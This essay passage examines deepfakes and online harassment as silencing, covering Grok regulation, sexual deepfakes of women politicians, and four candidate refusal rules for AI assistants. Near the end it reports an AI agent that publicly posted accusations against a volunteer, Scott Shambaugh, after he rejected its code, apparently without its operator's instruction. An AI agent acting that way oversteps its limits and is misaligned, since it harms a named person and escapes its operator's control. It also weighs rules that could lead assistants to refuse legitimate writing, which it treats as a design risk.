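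Regulators responded slowly to Grok's deepfakes. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation in January. By October it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". In early December she was still waiting for the Commission's decision.

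### Did the targets stop speaking?

Some targets of deepfakes protested loudly. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who found a sexualised image of herself on 5 January and publicly demanded that it be deleted. After Jess Asato, a British MP, criticised Musk and Grok, users made sexualised fakes of her, including a video in which someone appears to drug her with chloroform to rape her. She sued xAI for misusing her private information and breaking data protection law, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The timing of the fakes suggests that some users wanted to punish her for speaking, but they did not silence her.

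A fake pornographic video of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, spread in 2018. She wrote later that year that she had become much more cautious about what she posted online and had censored herself. She did not leave journalism, so someone counting resignations would have missed the effect on her.

These cases show that both reactions happen, but not how often each does. Women who gave up quietly are also less likely to appear in news reports than women who sued. *Women in an artificially enhanced information space* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), describes sexualised attacks on women in public roles as designed to undermine their credibility and deter them from taking part. This describes the attackers' aim, which many of them don't achieve.

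Counting who appears in such images is much easier. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) searched sites associated with deepfake pornography for 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and found 138 women and nine men, or about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) did the same for the European Parliament and found 46 women, about one in six, and four men.

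"Found" covers several kinds of result here. Only eight members of the European Parliament, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time, or about 3% of the women in parliament. Another 22 members appeared on what Shultz and colleagues call gateway pages, which put a politician's biography or portrait next to a link to an app that removes clothes from photographs. Many of the rest appeared only as a trace in search results, sometimes with no image behind it. The imbalance between women and men is still very large. But both counts cover only current members, so they can't show whether anyone left because of a deepfake or decided never to stand. Parties could find out more by asking women who turn down a candidacy why they did so.

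Shultz points out that anyone can make a deepfake from an official portrait alone, so a politician can become a target just by holding office. The reporter can escape the insults by covering sport, but an MP who avoids every controversial subject still has her portrait on the parliament's website. Keeping quiet would therefore protect her less than never standing for office. Shultz also found that more prominent members were more exposed. If deepfakes do deter women, they may therefore affect who runs for office and who seeks promotion more than what women say.

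### What the law covers

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. For adult targets, the Act lists psychological, financial and reputational harm, but not withdrawal from public life. Shultz objects that laws of this type do nothing until someone has made an image and someone else has found it, by which time it has usually spread.

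Shultz and colleagues report that Britain now has a 48-hour rule too. Parliament has also made it a crime in England and Wales to create such an image, even if nobody shares it. In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies their deadline to act against the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes, was only weeks away.

The EU has no fixed deadline for removal but has started to ban the tools. The ban applies from 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. AI systems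 must now also have adequate safeguards against this material, such as abuse detection, according to Kitson (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

A day after the EU's ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU. The ban's wording could also exclude many of Grok's images, since a picture of a woman in a bikini may show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity.

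### What silencing adds to consent

Suppose a man makes a sexual image of the councillor and never shows it to anyone. She doesn't find out, and she still attends every meeting and has her colleagues' respect. He hasn't silenced her, but he has wronged her by using her body in a way she never agreed to. Her lack of consent explains why this is wrong, and so does Rini and Cohen's idea of virtual domination.

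Suppose two councillors discover such images of themselves, and one resigns while the other sues. If the images were wrong mainly because they silence people, the image of the second councillor would be less wrong, and her courage would have weakened her own case. So silencing can't be the main reason to forbid these images, and a company whose policy already forbids them on grounds of consent, privacy and dignity doesn't need it as an additional reason.

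Silencing does help explain who else loses when the first councillor resigns. Even if the man who made the image apologised and paid her damages, and she was satisfied, the people who elected her would still have lost their representative. An argument about consent doesn't cover their loss, because he didn't need their consent to make the image.

This affects which remedies make sense. A platform that deletes an image within 48 hours has stopped publishing it, but records of it may remain in search results. More than a month after the authorities seized one large deepfake site, Shultz could still find 47 records from it through Google. A constituent who looks up the councillor's name may see one of these before anything she has said about local issues. If part of the aim is to keep her in public life, clearing the search results matters about as much as deleting the image. Shultz and colleagues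 recommend that search engines drop every result from a seized site, and that regulators act without waiting for victims to report images. Their main concern is the burden on victims, but searching for fakes of herself also takes time a councillor could spend on council business.

Public role is a bad way to rank victims, though the silencing view might also suggest that a fake of a councillor is worse than a fake of a private person because it may harm a whole town. A 15-year-old whose classmates share a fake of her has just as strong a claim over her own body, and she may stop speaking in class. A target's public role is a better reason to add remedies, such as help with search results, than to take other cases less seriously.

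Deepfakes that fabricate statements are usually wrong because they deceive, and the idea of silencing adds little. But deception doesn't fully explain every case. Suppose a councillor thinks the town should close its swimming pool and plans to say so after the budget. Someone who heard her say it at dinner makes a video in which she announces it now. Viewers learn her real opinion, the opinion isn't intimate, and the video may not even hurt her reputation. Their only false belief is that she has announced it. That matters because whoever made the video took the decision to announce it away from her. A concern for people's power over their own speech explains this wrong better than a concern for accurate information does.

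### Laughing at the prime minister

Labelled satire is the hard case for the silencing view, because the usual objections to deepfakes don't apply. A labelled deepfake might show a prime minister asleep during a debate about hospitals. The label tells viewers that the video is fake, the video shows nothing intimate, and few people think satirists need a prime minister's consent to mock him. But the video can still damage his standing, and that kind of effect counts under the silencing view.

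Rini and Cohen's argument doesn't depend on deception either. The politician in their pig video suffers although most viewers realise that it is fake. If the hospital video becomes so popular that interviewers keep asking about it, the prime minister will have to answer for a nap he never took. Unless something makes this pressure legitimate, it is illocutionary harm, and much effective political satire causes it. The obvious justification is that the nap represents his real neglect of hospitals, for which he does owe the public an explanation, whereas the pig represents nothing real. But somebody has to decide which invented scenes have a point, and the prime minister's supporters will rarely see a point in scenes that criticise him.

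Defenders of the silencing view have better replies than this. The prime minister can answer in front of millions of people, and his ministers will still recognise his orders. Under Ronzoni's definition, he is silenced only if he loses the capacity to perform speech acts that he has a rightful claim to perform, and he has no rightful claim to be free from ridicule. The satirist usually has much less power than the prime minister, so a rule that protected the prime minister would be more likely to silence the satirist.

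These replies become weaker as the target becomes less powerful. Suppose a property developer pays for a weekly video, labelled as AI-generated, that shows a newly elected councillor as a fool, and these are the only videos of her the town has seen. She may well give up. Someone who holds the silencing view should worry more about her than about the prime minister. Most liberals will answer that anyone who votes on other people's taxes has to put up with mockery, and that a rule to protect the weak would need someone to decide who is weak. That can be hard to judge, because a councillor who looks powerless to the developer's lawyers may look very powerful to a tenant whose street she can have demolished.

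Labels don't always work either. In May 2018 the Flemish Socialist Party released a fake video of Donald Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. His mouth moved out of time with the rest of his face, and at the end he said that climate change was fake, "just like this video". Some commenters on the party's Facebook page still seemed to think the video was real.

Larger labels might help those viewers, but they can also crowd out satirists by ruining their jokes. In 2024, California tried to keep fakes from crowding out the truth with a law that restricted deceptive deepfakes about elections and required satirical ones to carry a label in type as large as the largest other text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued the state. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October, partly because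 the label would have filled the screen and drowned out the joke, and ruled in 2025 that the law violated the First Amendment.

A label does much less to excuse a sexual image. A satirist might make a realistic video of the prime minister in bed with an oil executive, label it clearly as a joke, and say that it is about energy policy. The EU's ban, as Faisal describes it, depends on whether the person depicted consented, not on whether anyone was fooled, so the label would probably not exempt the video. The loss to political debate is small, because the ban covers only realistic images and the satirist can still draw a cartoon.

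## What rules for assistants would each view support?

An assistant has only seconds to respond to a request for a fake video or 200 insults, so a company has to turn its opinion about silencing into instructions a model can follow. The four rules below are reconstructions of what people holding different positions would recommend. None of the companies or philosophers discussed so far has proposed them in these words.

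1. Harm rule: refuse a request if the output is likely to cause, or help to cause, injury to identifiable people, such as violence, fraud or severe distress.
2. Silencing rule: follow the harm rule, and also refuse if the output is likely to stop people from speaking, or stop others from believing or understanding them, unless the value of the output outweighs that loss. Give extra weight to groups whom many people already disbelieve.
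3. Liberal rule: refuse only threats, fraud, impersonation and intimate images made without consent, whatever opinion the user wants to express.
4. Conduct rule: refuse help whose evident purpose is to make a particular person stop speaking by intimidation, deception or volume, whatever opinions the user and the target hold.

### What each rule asks of an assistant

Hardly anyone objects to the reason behind the harm rule, since even defenders of the liberal view accept that injury can justify some limits. To apply the rule, the assistant has to predict whether a particular person is likely to get hurt. Users can override it for harm to themselves, but the resident can't accept severe distress on the reporter's behalf. The assistant could offer him one blunt letter to her editor instead of 200 insults.

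The harm rule would not protect the reporter if the messages bored her without distressing her. It might also hinder her reporting, because an accurate article about a corrupt mayor can cause him severe distress. The company could exclude distress that people bring on themselves through wrongdoing, but then the assistant would have to decide who has done wrong.

The silencing rule gives extra weight to some groups because the same words can do them more damage. An article claiming that surgeons exaggerate will probably not stop anyone from believing a surgeon, but a similar article about nurses who trained abroad may lead a manager to ignore the next medication error one of them reports. The assistant therefore has to predict how readers will treat people who may never hear about the request. A user couldn't override the rule by insisting, but a good reason could outweigh the damage, as when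 a teacher needs a sample of prejudiced writing for a lesson. Otherwise the assistant could offer something narrower, such as an essay criticising one doctrine or the public statements of named leaders.

This rule could backfire badly. Suppose a woman who has left a strict religious group wants to write that its elders lie to outsiders about child abuse. The assistant might refuse to help because her article would discredit members of a group that many people already distrust, even though she may be the one nobody has believed for 20 years.

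Under the liberal rule, the assistant checks for threats, fraud, impersonation and intimate images, and leaves readers to judge everything else. It doesn't have to predict who will fall silent. Consent can lift some of these limits, since an actor may want an imitation of her own voice, but no user can lift the ban on threatening other people. The assistant can often express a user's opinion without the threat attached to it. If a man asks for a letter telling a councillor to save the swimming pool because "we know where you live", the assistant could write one that promises to campaign against her instead.

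An assistant following the liberal rule would rarely refuse ordinary users by mistake. It would also write the 200 insults, the 200 polite questions for the reporter and the 40 truthful complaints about the activist. Some liberals would find that too permissive, since an assistant could limit volume without favouring any opinion.

The conduct rule is meant for those cases. It applies only if the request has a particular target, the user evidently wants that person to stop speaking, and the method is intimidation, deception or volume. A journalist who hopes one accurate article will end a mayor's career uses none of those methods, and the tourist office that published 4,000 cheerful posts had no particular target. A user can't override the rule by insisting, but an explanation may show that the purpose is innocent, as when an editor wants sample insults to test the newspaper's spam filter.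 If the purpose isn't innocent, the assistant can still help the user make his point once.

Users who hide their purpose will often get past this rule, and the assistant may also refuse the wrong people. For example, a woman might ask for a stern letter warning her former husband that she will go to court if he keeps messaging her. She hopes to frighten him into stopping, but the rule should allow the letter because he can still talk to anyone who wants to listen. A property developer who wants to frighten a blogger out of publishing accurate posts is trying to keep the blogger from reaching willing readers, even if his letter also mentions court.

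### The six requests under the four rules

| Request | Harm rule | Silencing rule | Liberal rule | Conduct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 insults, "so she stops writing about us" | Refuse | Refuse | Help, if none is a threat | Refuse |
| One harsh, accurate critique | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| Sexual image of a councillor | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse only if the purpose is evident |
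| Labelled satire of a prime minister | Help | Help, but reconsider for a weaker target | Help | Help |
| False complaints about an activist | Probably refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Essay against believing a religious group | Probably help | Refuse, or offer something narrower | Help | Help |

The liberal rule allows the insults because remarks about a reporter's prose and haircut are neither threats nor fraud. Its defenders may add that a company that refuses to write rude messages to journalists will soon refuse to write rude letters to members of parliament. But the usual reasons for protecting an opinion apply poorly to the 200th message expressing it, since the reporter has known what the resident thinks of her since the first.

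The conduct rule does not fully cover the sexual image, because a man who makes one for his own amusement may not care whether the councillor ever speaks again. A company that adopted the rule would also need a ban on such images, along with its usual rules on violence and fraud.

All four rules probably exclude the false complaints, but their results would differ if the complaints were true. An assistant following the conduct rule would refuse to write 40 accurate complaints for someone who says he wants the account closed, though it would help with one. This may be the rule's most doubtful result, because platforms ask users to report violations and the activist would have committed them.

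The silencing rule gives a different result for the essay than the other three rules do. The harm rule probably allows the essay because it names nobody. The essay also contains nothing on the liberal rule's short list and isn't aimed at a particular person.

Someone who holds the silencing view will say that the other three rules don't address the greater loss. The insults may make one reporter give up her subject, but the essay could help make thousands of people lose credibility on every subject. Members can't easily answer it, because its readers have just learned not to believe them. An assistant could also write the essay for anyone who asked, in as many versions as they liked.

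Defenders of the liberal view will reply that the essay discredits anyone only if it persuades readers, and that readers are entitled to be persuaded. They will also ask which groups qualify for protection. Believers, people who have left a religion and atheists are all distrusted in some places, and a company that protects one of these groups may make it harder for another to complain about the protected group.

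Some of this disagreement disappears if the assistant is accurate. Even under the liberal rule, it can tell the user that it knows of no evidence that members lie more than other people, and it can leave invented statistics out of the essay. But the user may be content with true anecdotes and bad reasoning. The assistant would help with that essay under the liberal rule, perhaps adding the best objection to it, and would refuse under the silencing rule. The two sides still disagree about whether a company should protect third parties from arguments whose flaws readers could notice but may not.

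### What an assistant can know

Users control most of what an assistant can learn about their purpose. The resident revealed his by saying he wanted the reporter to stop. Next time he might ask for 200 put-downs for a comedy sketch about a local journalist. He could also ask for ten insults in each of 20 conversations, or have 20 friends ask for ten each, and every conversation would look like ordinary rudeness.

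Honest users can seem to have worse intentions than they do. A man who writes "I wish she'd shut up" before asking for help with a letter of complaint is probably just annoyed. An assistant that treated the remark as a plan to silence her would refuse to help him because he was frank.

The software also limits what an assistant can see. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an assistant running inside another company's application can't know whether a separate user exists, or what that user sees. ChatGPT may also shorten a very long conversation to its newest and most relevant parts. If the resident stated his purpose at the start and then spent hours on other things, the model might no longer have that statement when he asked for the last 50 insults.

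An assistant can still learn something from the form of a request. A large batch of differently worded hostile messages to one real person has few innocent uses, even if the user says they are for comedy. The assistant could ask what the messages are for. A determined harasser will lie, but someone with a legitimate reason, such as an editor testing a spam filter, can answer in a sentence.

A company has to look at the whole account to connect the 20 conversations. Anthropic already monitors its products for violations, and forbids users to spread malicious activity over several accounts to avoid detection. But a system that detects repeated hostility towards one person has to record whom users write about. The same record might show that a nurse had drafted three complaints about her manager, or that a woman was planning to leave her husband. The reporter might look like the worst offender,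 since she could easily have asked for help with 200 critical paragraphs about the same councillor in a year.

Some people would stop asking for help if they knew about such a record, so monitoring meant to protect speakers could deter others. A company could deter fewer people by counting only requests for batches of hostile messages, deleting the count after a month, and having a person review an account only after several such requests. The company still wouldn't detect a campaign that someone had split between ChatGPT, Claude and a model on their own computer.

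### Agents that post on their own

A rule about requests is harder to apply when an agent posts something nobody requested. For example, an agent published accusations against Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. Its operator claimed not to have told it to do so.

The four rules would not handle that post very well. The harm rule might have held the agent back if it had predicted that a public accusation of prejudice would distress Shambaugh. The liberal rule would have allowed the post, because its list includes invented details about a person only when they amount to fraud. The silencing rule would have given Shambaugh no extra weight, because volunteer programmers are not a group that people generally disbelieve. Even the conduct rule fits awkwardly, because pressing Shambaugh to accept the code is different from making him stop speaking, though accepting it would have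 meant taking back his refusal.

A rule about actions would work better here. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. Its examples of errors in carrying out a task include producing inaccurate, damaging information about a person, which social media may amplify. An agent that took both points seriously would check its facts and ask its operator before publishing an accusation against a named person. A general instruction to post whatever it likes shouldn't count as approval. Some operators will approve posts without reading them, but others can still hold them responsible for that decision.

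Agents also have an advantage over assistants that only write text, because they can count the messages they send. Suppose someone tells an agent to get a broken streetlight repaired, and it emails the same council clerk every hour for a week. The emails are polite and nobody wants the clerk to stop speaking, so the conduct rule doesn't apply, but she still has 168 emails to read. A limit of one unanswered message a day would prevent this without anyone having to judge the sender's purpose. The company would have to apply the limit to all of an operator's agents together, or someone could run 50 agents and send 50 messages a day. The limit wouldn't affect 4,000 parents who each had an agent send one message about a school closure.

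### Help for the person under attack

Refusing the resident doesn't help the reporter if he gets his insults elsewhere. A company can also help her directly, without deciding what anyone else may say. The silencing view gives companies a reason to offer this help, since Langton wants free speech to include "hands-on enablement". Liberals can support it too, since it adds speech without removing any. *The role of AI in counterspeech*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, describes four stages at which AI can assist people who face hate speech: detecting it, deciding whether and how to respond, writing the response and dealing with the aftermath.

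Suppose the reporter gives an assistant her 200 messages. It could sort them by date into a log, point out that many repeat the same complaint in the same order, and prepare a summary for her editor or the police. The log should quote each message exactly and link to the original. If the assistant invented even one quotation, the resident could use it to argue that the reporter had made up the rest.

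Rules written to restrain harassers can obstruct this kind of help. Anthropic forbids users to track a person by monitoring his online activities without his consent. A target who keeps a daily record of everything the resident posts about her is arguably doing that. Anthropic's exception for journalism might cover the reporter, but the councillor isn't a journalist. A company could let people record what others publish about them and still forbid them to track everything else those people do.

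Under Anthropic's policy, a business that uses Claude to prepare legal documents for people to sign or file must have a qualified person review them. This protects targets from bad advice, but a small charity may be unable to pay a lawyer to check every application for a court order. It could still use an assistant to organize the evidence, which may be most of the work.

Helping a target make her case takes more than fluent writing. The foreign-trained nurse may need to compare her error reports with the ward's records, anticipate her managers' objections and find out who else must receive a copy. An assistant can do much of this under any of the four rules. The silencing rule would favour putting more effort into helping her because her managers already doubt her, while the liberal rule would favour offering everyone the same help, including the managers. The resident may sincerely believe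 that the reporter is silencing him, and the assistant can help him write to the paper without first deciding which of them is right.

### Do AI-written replies work?

An assistant can also help people answer hateful posts. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, the largest field experiment with AI-written replies, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) randomly assigned 2,664 X users who had posted hateful content to receive one public reply or none. Some replies came from a short list of fixed messages, while Meta's Llama 3 wrote others to fit the particular post. Each reply either appealed to empathy or warned about consequences.

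| Reply | Deleted the hateful post | Average hateful posts in the next two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 |
| Fixed appeal to empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 |
| Fixed warning | 7.7% | 8.04 |
| AI-written appeal to empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 |
| AI-written warning | 5.2% | 9.16 |

The fixed warning reduced later hateful posts by about one per person, a statistically significant effect, but the AI-written warning had no significant effect. People who received an AI-written appeal to empathy were significantly less likely to delete their post than people who received no reply. They also posted somewhat less hate afterwards, but that difference could easily be chance. The researchers made many comparisons, and several results only just passed the usual threshold for significance, so the experiment is better evidence that tailored replies didn't help than that they made people behave worse.

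Replies written by people did better in another experiment. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, studied the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Some replies asked the sender to think about how the targets felt, or to compare the targets' experience with being attacked online themselves. Of the senders who got one of these replies, 8.7% deleted the tweet, compared with 5.1% of those who got no reply. Their tweets also got fewer likes, partly because more of the tweets were deleted. The share of their tweets that were xenophobic didn't fall significantly over the next four weeks.

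A target who is thinking of replying should know that of 418 answers to the researchers' messages, 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the xenophobic point or attacked the account that sent the message. An assistant that drafts a reply for the reporter should warn her that she may get more abuse, and offer to help a colleague reply instead.

Longer conversations seem to change beliefs more. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. According to The Forward, a third discussed the theory with a version of Claude instructed to debunk it, a third chatted with Claude about something unrelated, and the rest received a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. ADL (2025), a Jewish civil rights organisation that supported the research, reported that the debunking conversations reduced belief by 16%,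 and that favourability towards Jews rose by 25% among participants who had begun with an unfavourable view.

This result matters for discrediting because people who drop a conspiracy theory about a group have one less reason to disbelieve its members. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and most readers of the essay about the religious group won't ask an assistant to argue with them. The assistant doesn't need to pretend to be human. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* describes a 2025 study in which such conversations weakened conspiracy beliefs whether the researchers presented the chatbot as an AI or as a person.

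In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) asked two groups, each of about 2,400 people, to rate how persuasive AI-written replies to toxic Reddit comments seemed. Replies did best when the model had seen the preceding messages and, in one version, ten of the commenter's earlier posts. Extra training on examples of counterspeech and Reddit conversations made the replies worse. Between 3% and 13% of the replies from these retrained versions were themselves toxic, and in the worst version 91% showed no attempt to correct the commenter's behaviour. The model, Llama 2, was about three years old, and current models may avoid such failures. The study did not measure whether the replies changed commenters' minds.

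An assistant might write a better reply to a stranger after reading ten of their old posts, but a user could misuse the resulting profile. An assistant that builds such profiles for the reporter could also build one of her for the resident, who would learn which insults are likely to hurt her most.

AI-written replies can also discourage other people from speaking. In *Echoes of Norms* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 52 young adults in China who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent each read eight hateful posts and a GPT-5 chatbot's replies to them. They generally found the chatbot credible but its reasoning shallow. Some felt encouraged to join in, while others felt it had answered for them. Its weak arguments put some people off and provoked others into arguing better themselves. The study was small and had no group that saw the posts without the chatbot, so it can't show how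 often each reaction would occur. But on the silencing view, a chatbot that answers every hateful post could do some harm if bystanders stay quiet because of it.

The writer's own voice can suffer as well. Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, asked ten people to answer three hateful messages alone and then again with an AI tool. Other participants rated the assisted replies higher on average, especially for empathy, though practice could explain some of the improvement. The assisted replies took 3.9 minutes instead of 2.5. Some users wanted to express anger, as a woman might after reading an attack on her religion. The tool steered them towards sympathy because its instructions ranked its own guidelines above what the user had written.

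*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, which covers more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter, found the least hate after people stated a plain opinion without insults. The study was observational, so calmer discussions may have attracted plainer replies. An assistant helping a target of hate write a reply could reasonably begin with what she wants to say, remove any threats, and leave her anger in unless she asks for something gentler.

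None of these experiments measured whether the people under attack kept speaking. Deleted posts and changed beliefs may help them, but a reporter could return to the council because a colleague defended her, even if the resident deleted no posts. A better test would offer some targets an assistant that sorts messages, keeps records and drafts replies. It would then compare how much they publish over the next six months with how much similar targets publish without the assistant.

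The effects are also small, so people may be tempted to send more replies. In both field experiments on hateful posts, researchers used accounts that looked like ordinary users' and sent each person a single reply. A campaign group that used an assistant to copy this method would be creating the fake personas that Anthropic forbids. If the reporter's supporters asked for 200 replies from invented neighbours to stop the resident posting about her, the assistant would refuse under the conduct rule, as it refused the resident. It could still help each supporter write one reply under their own name.
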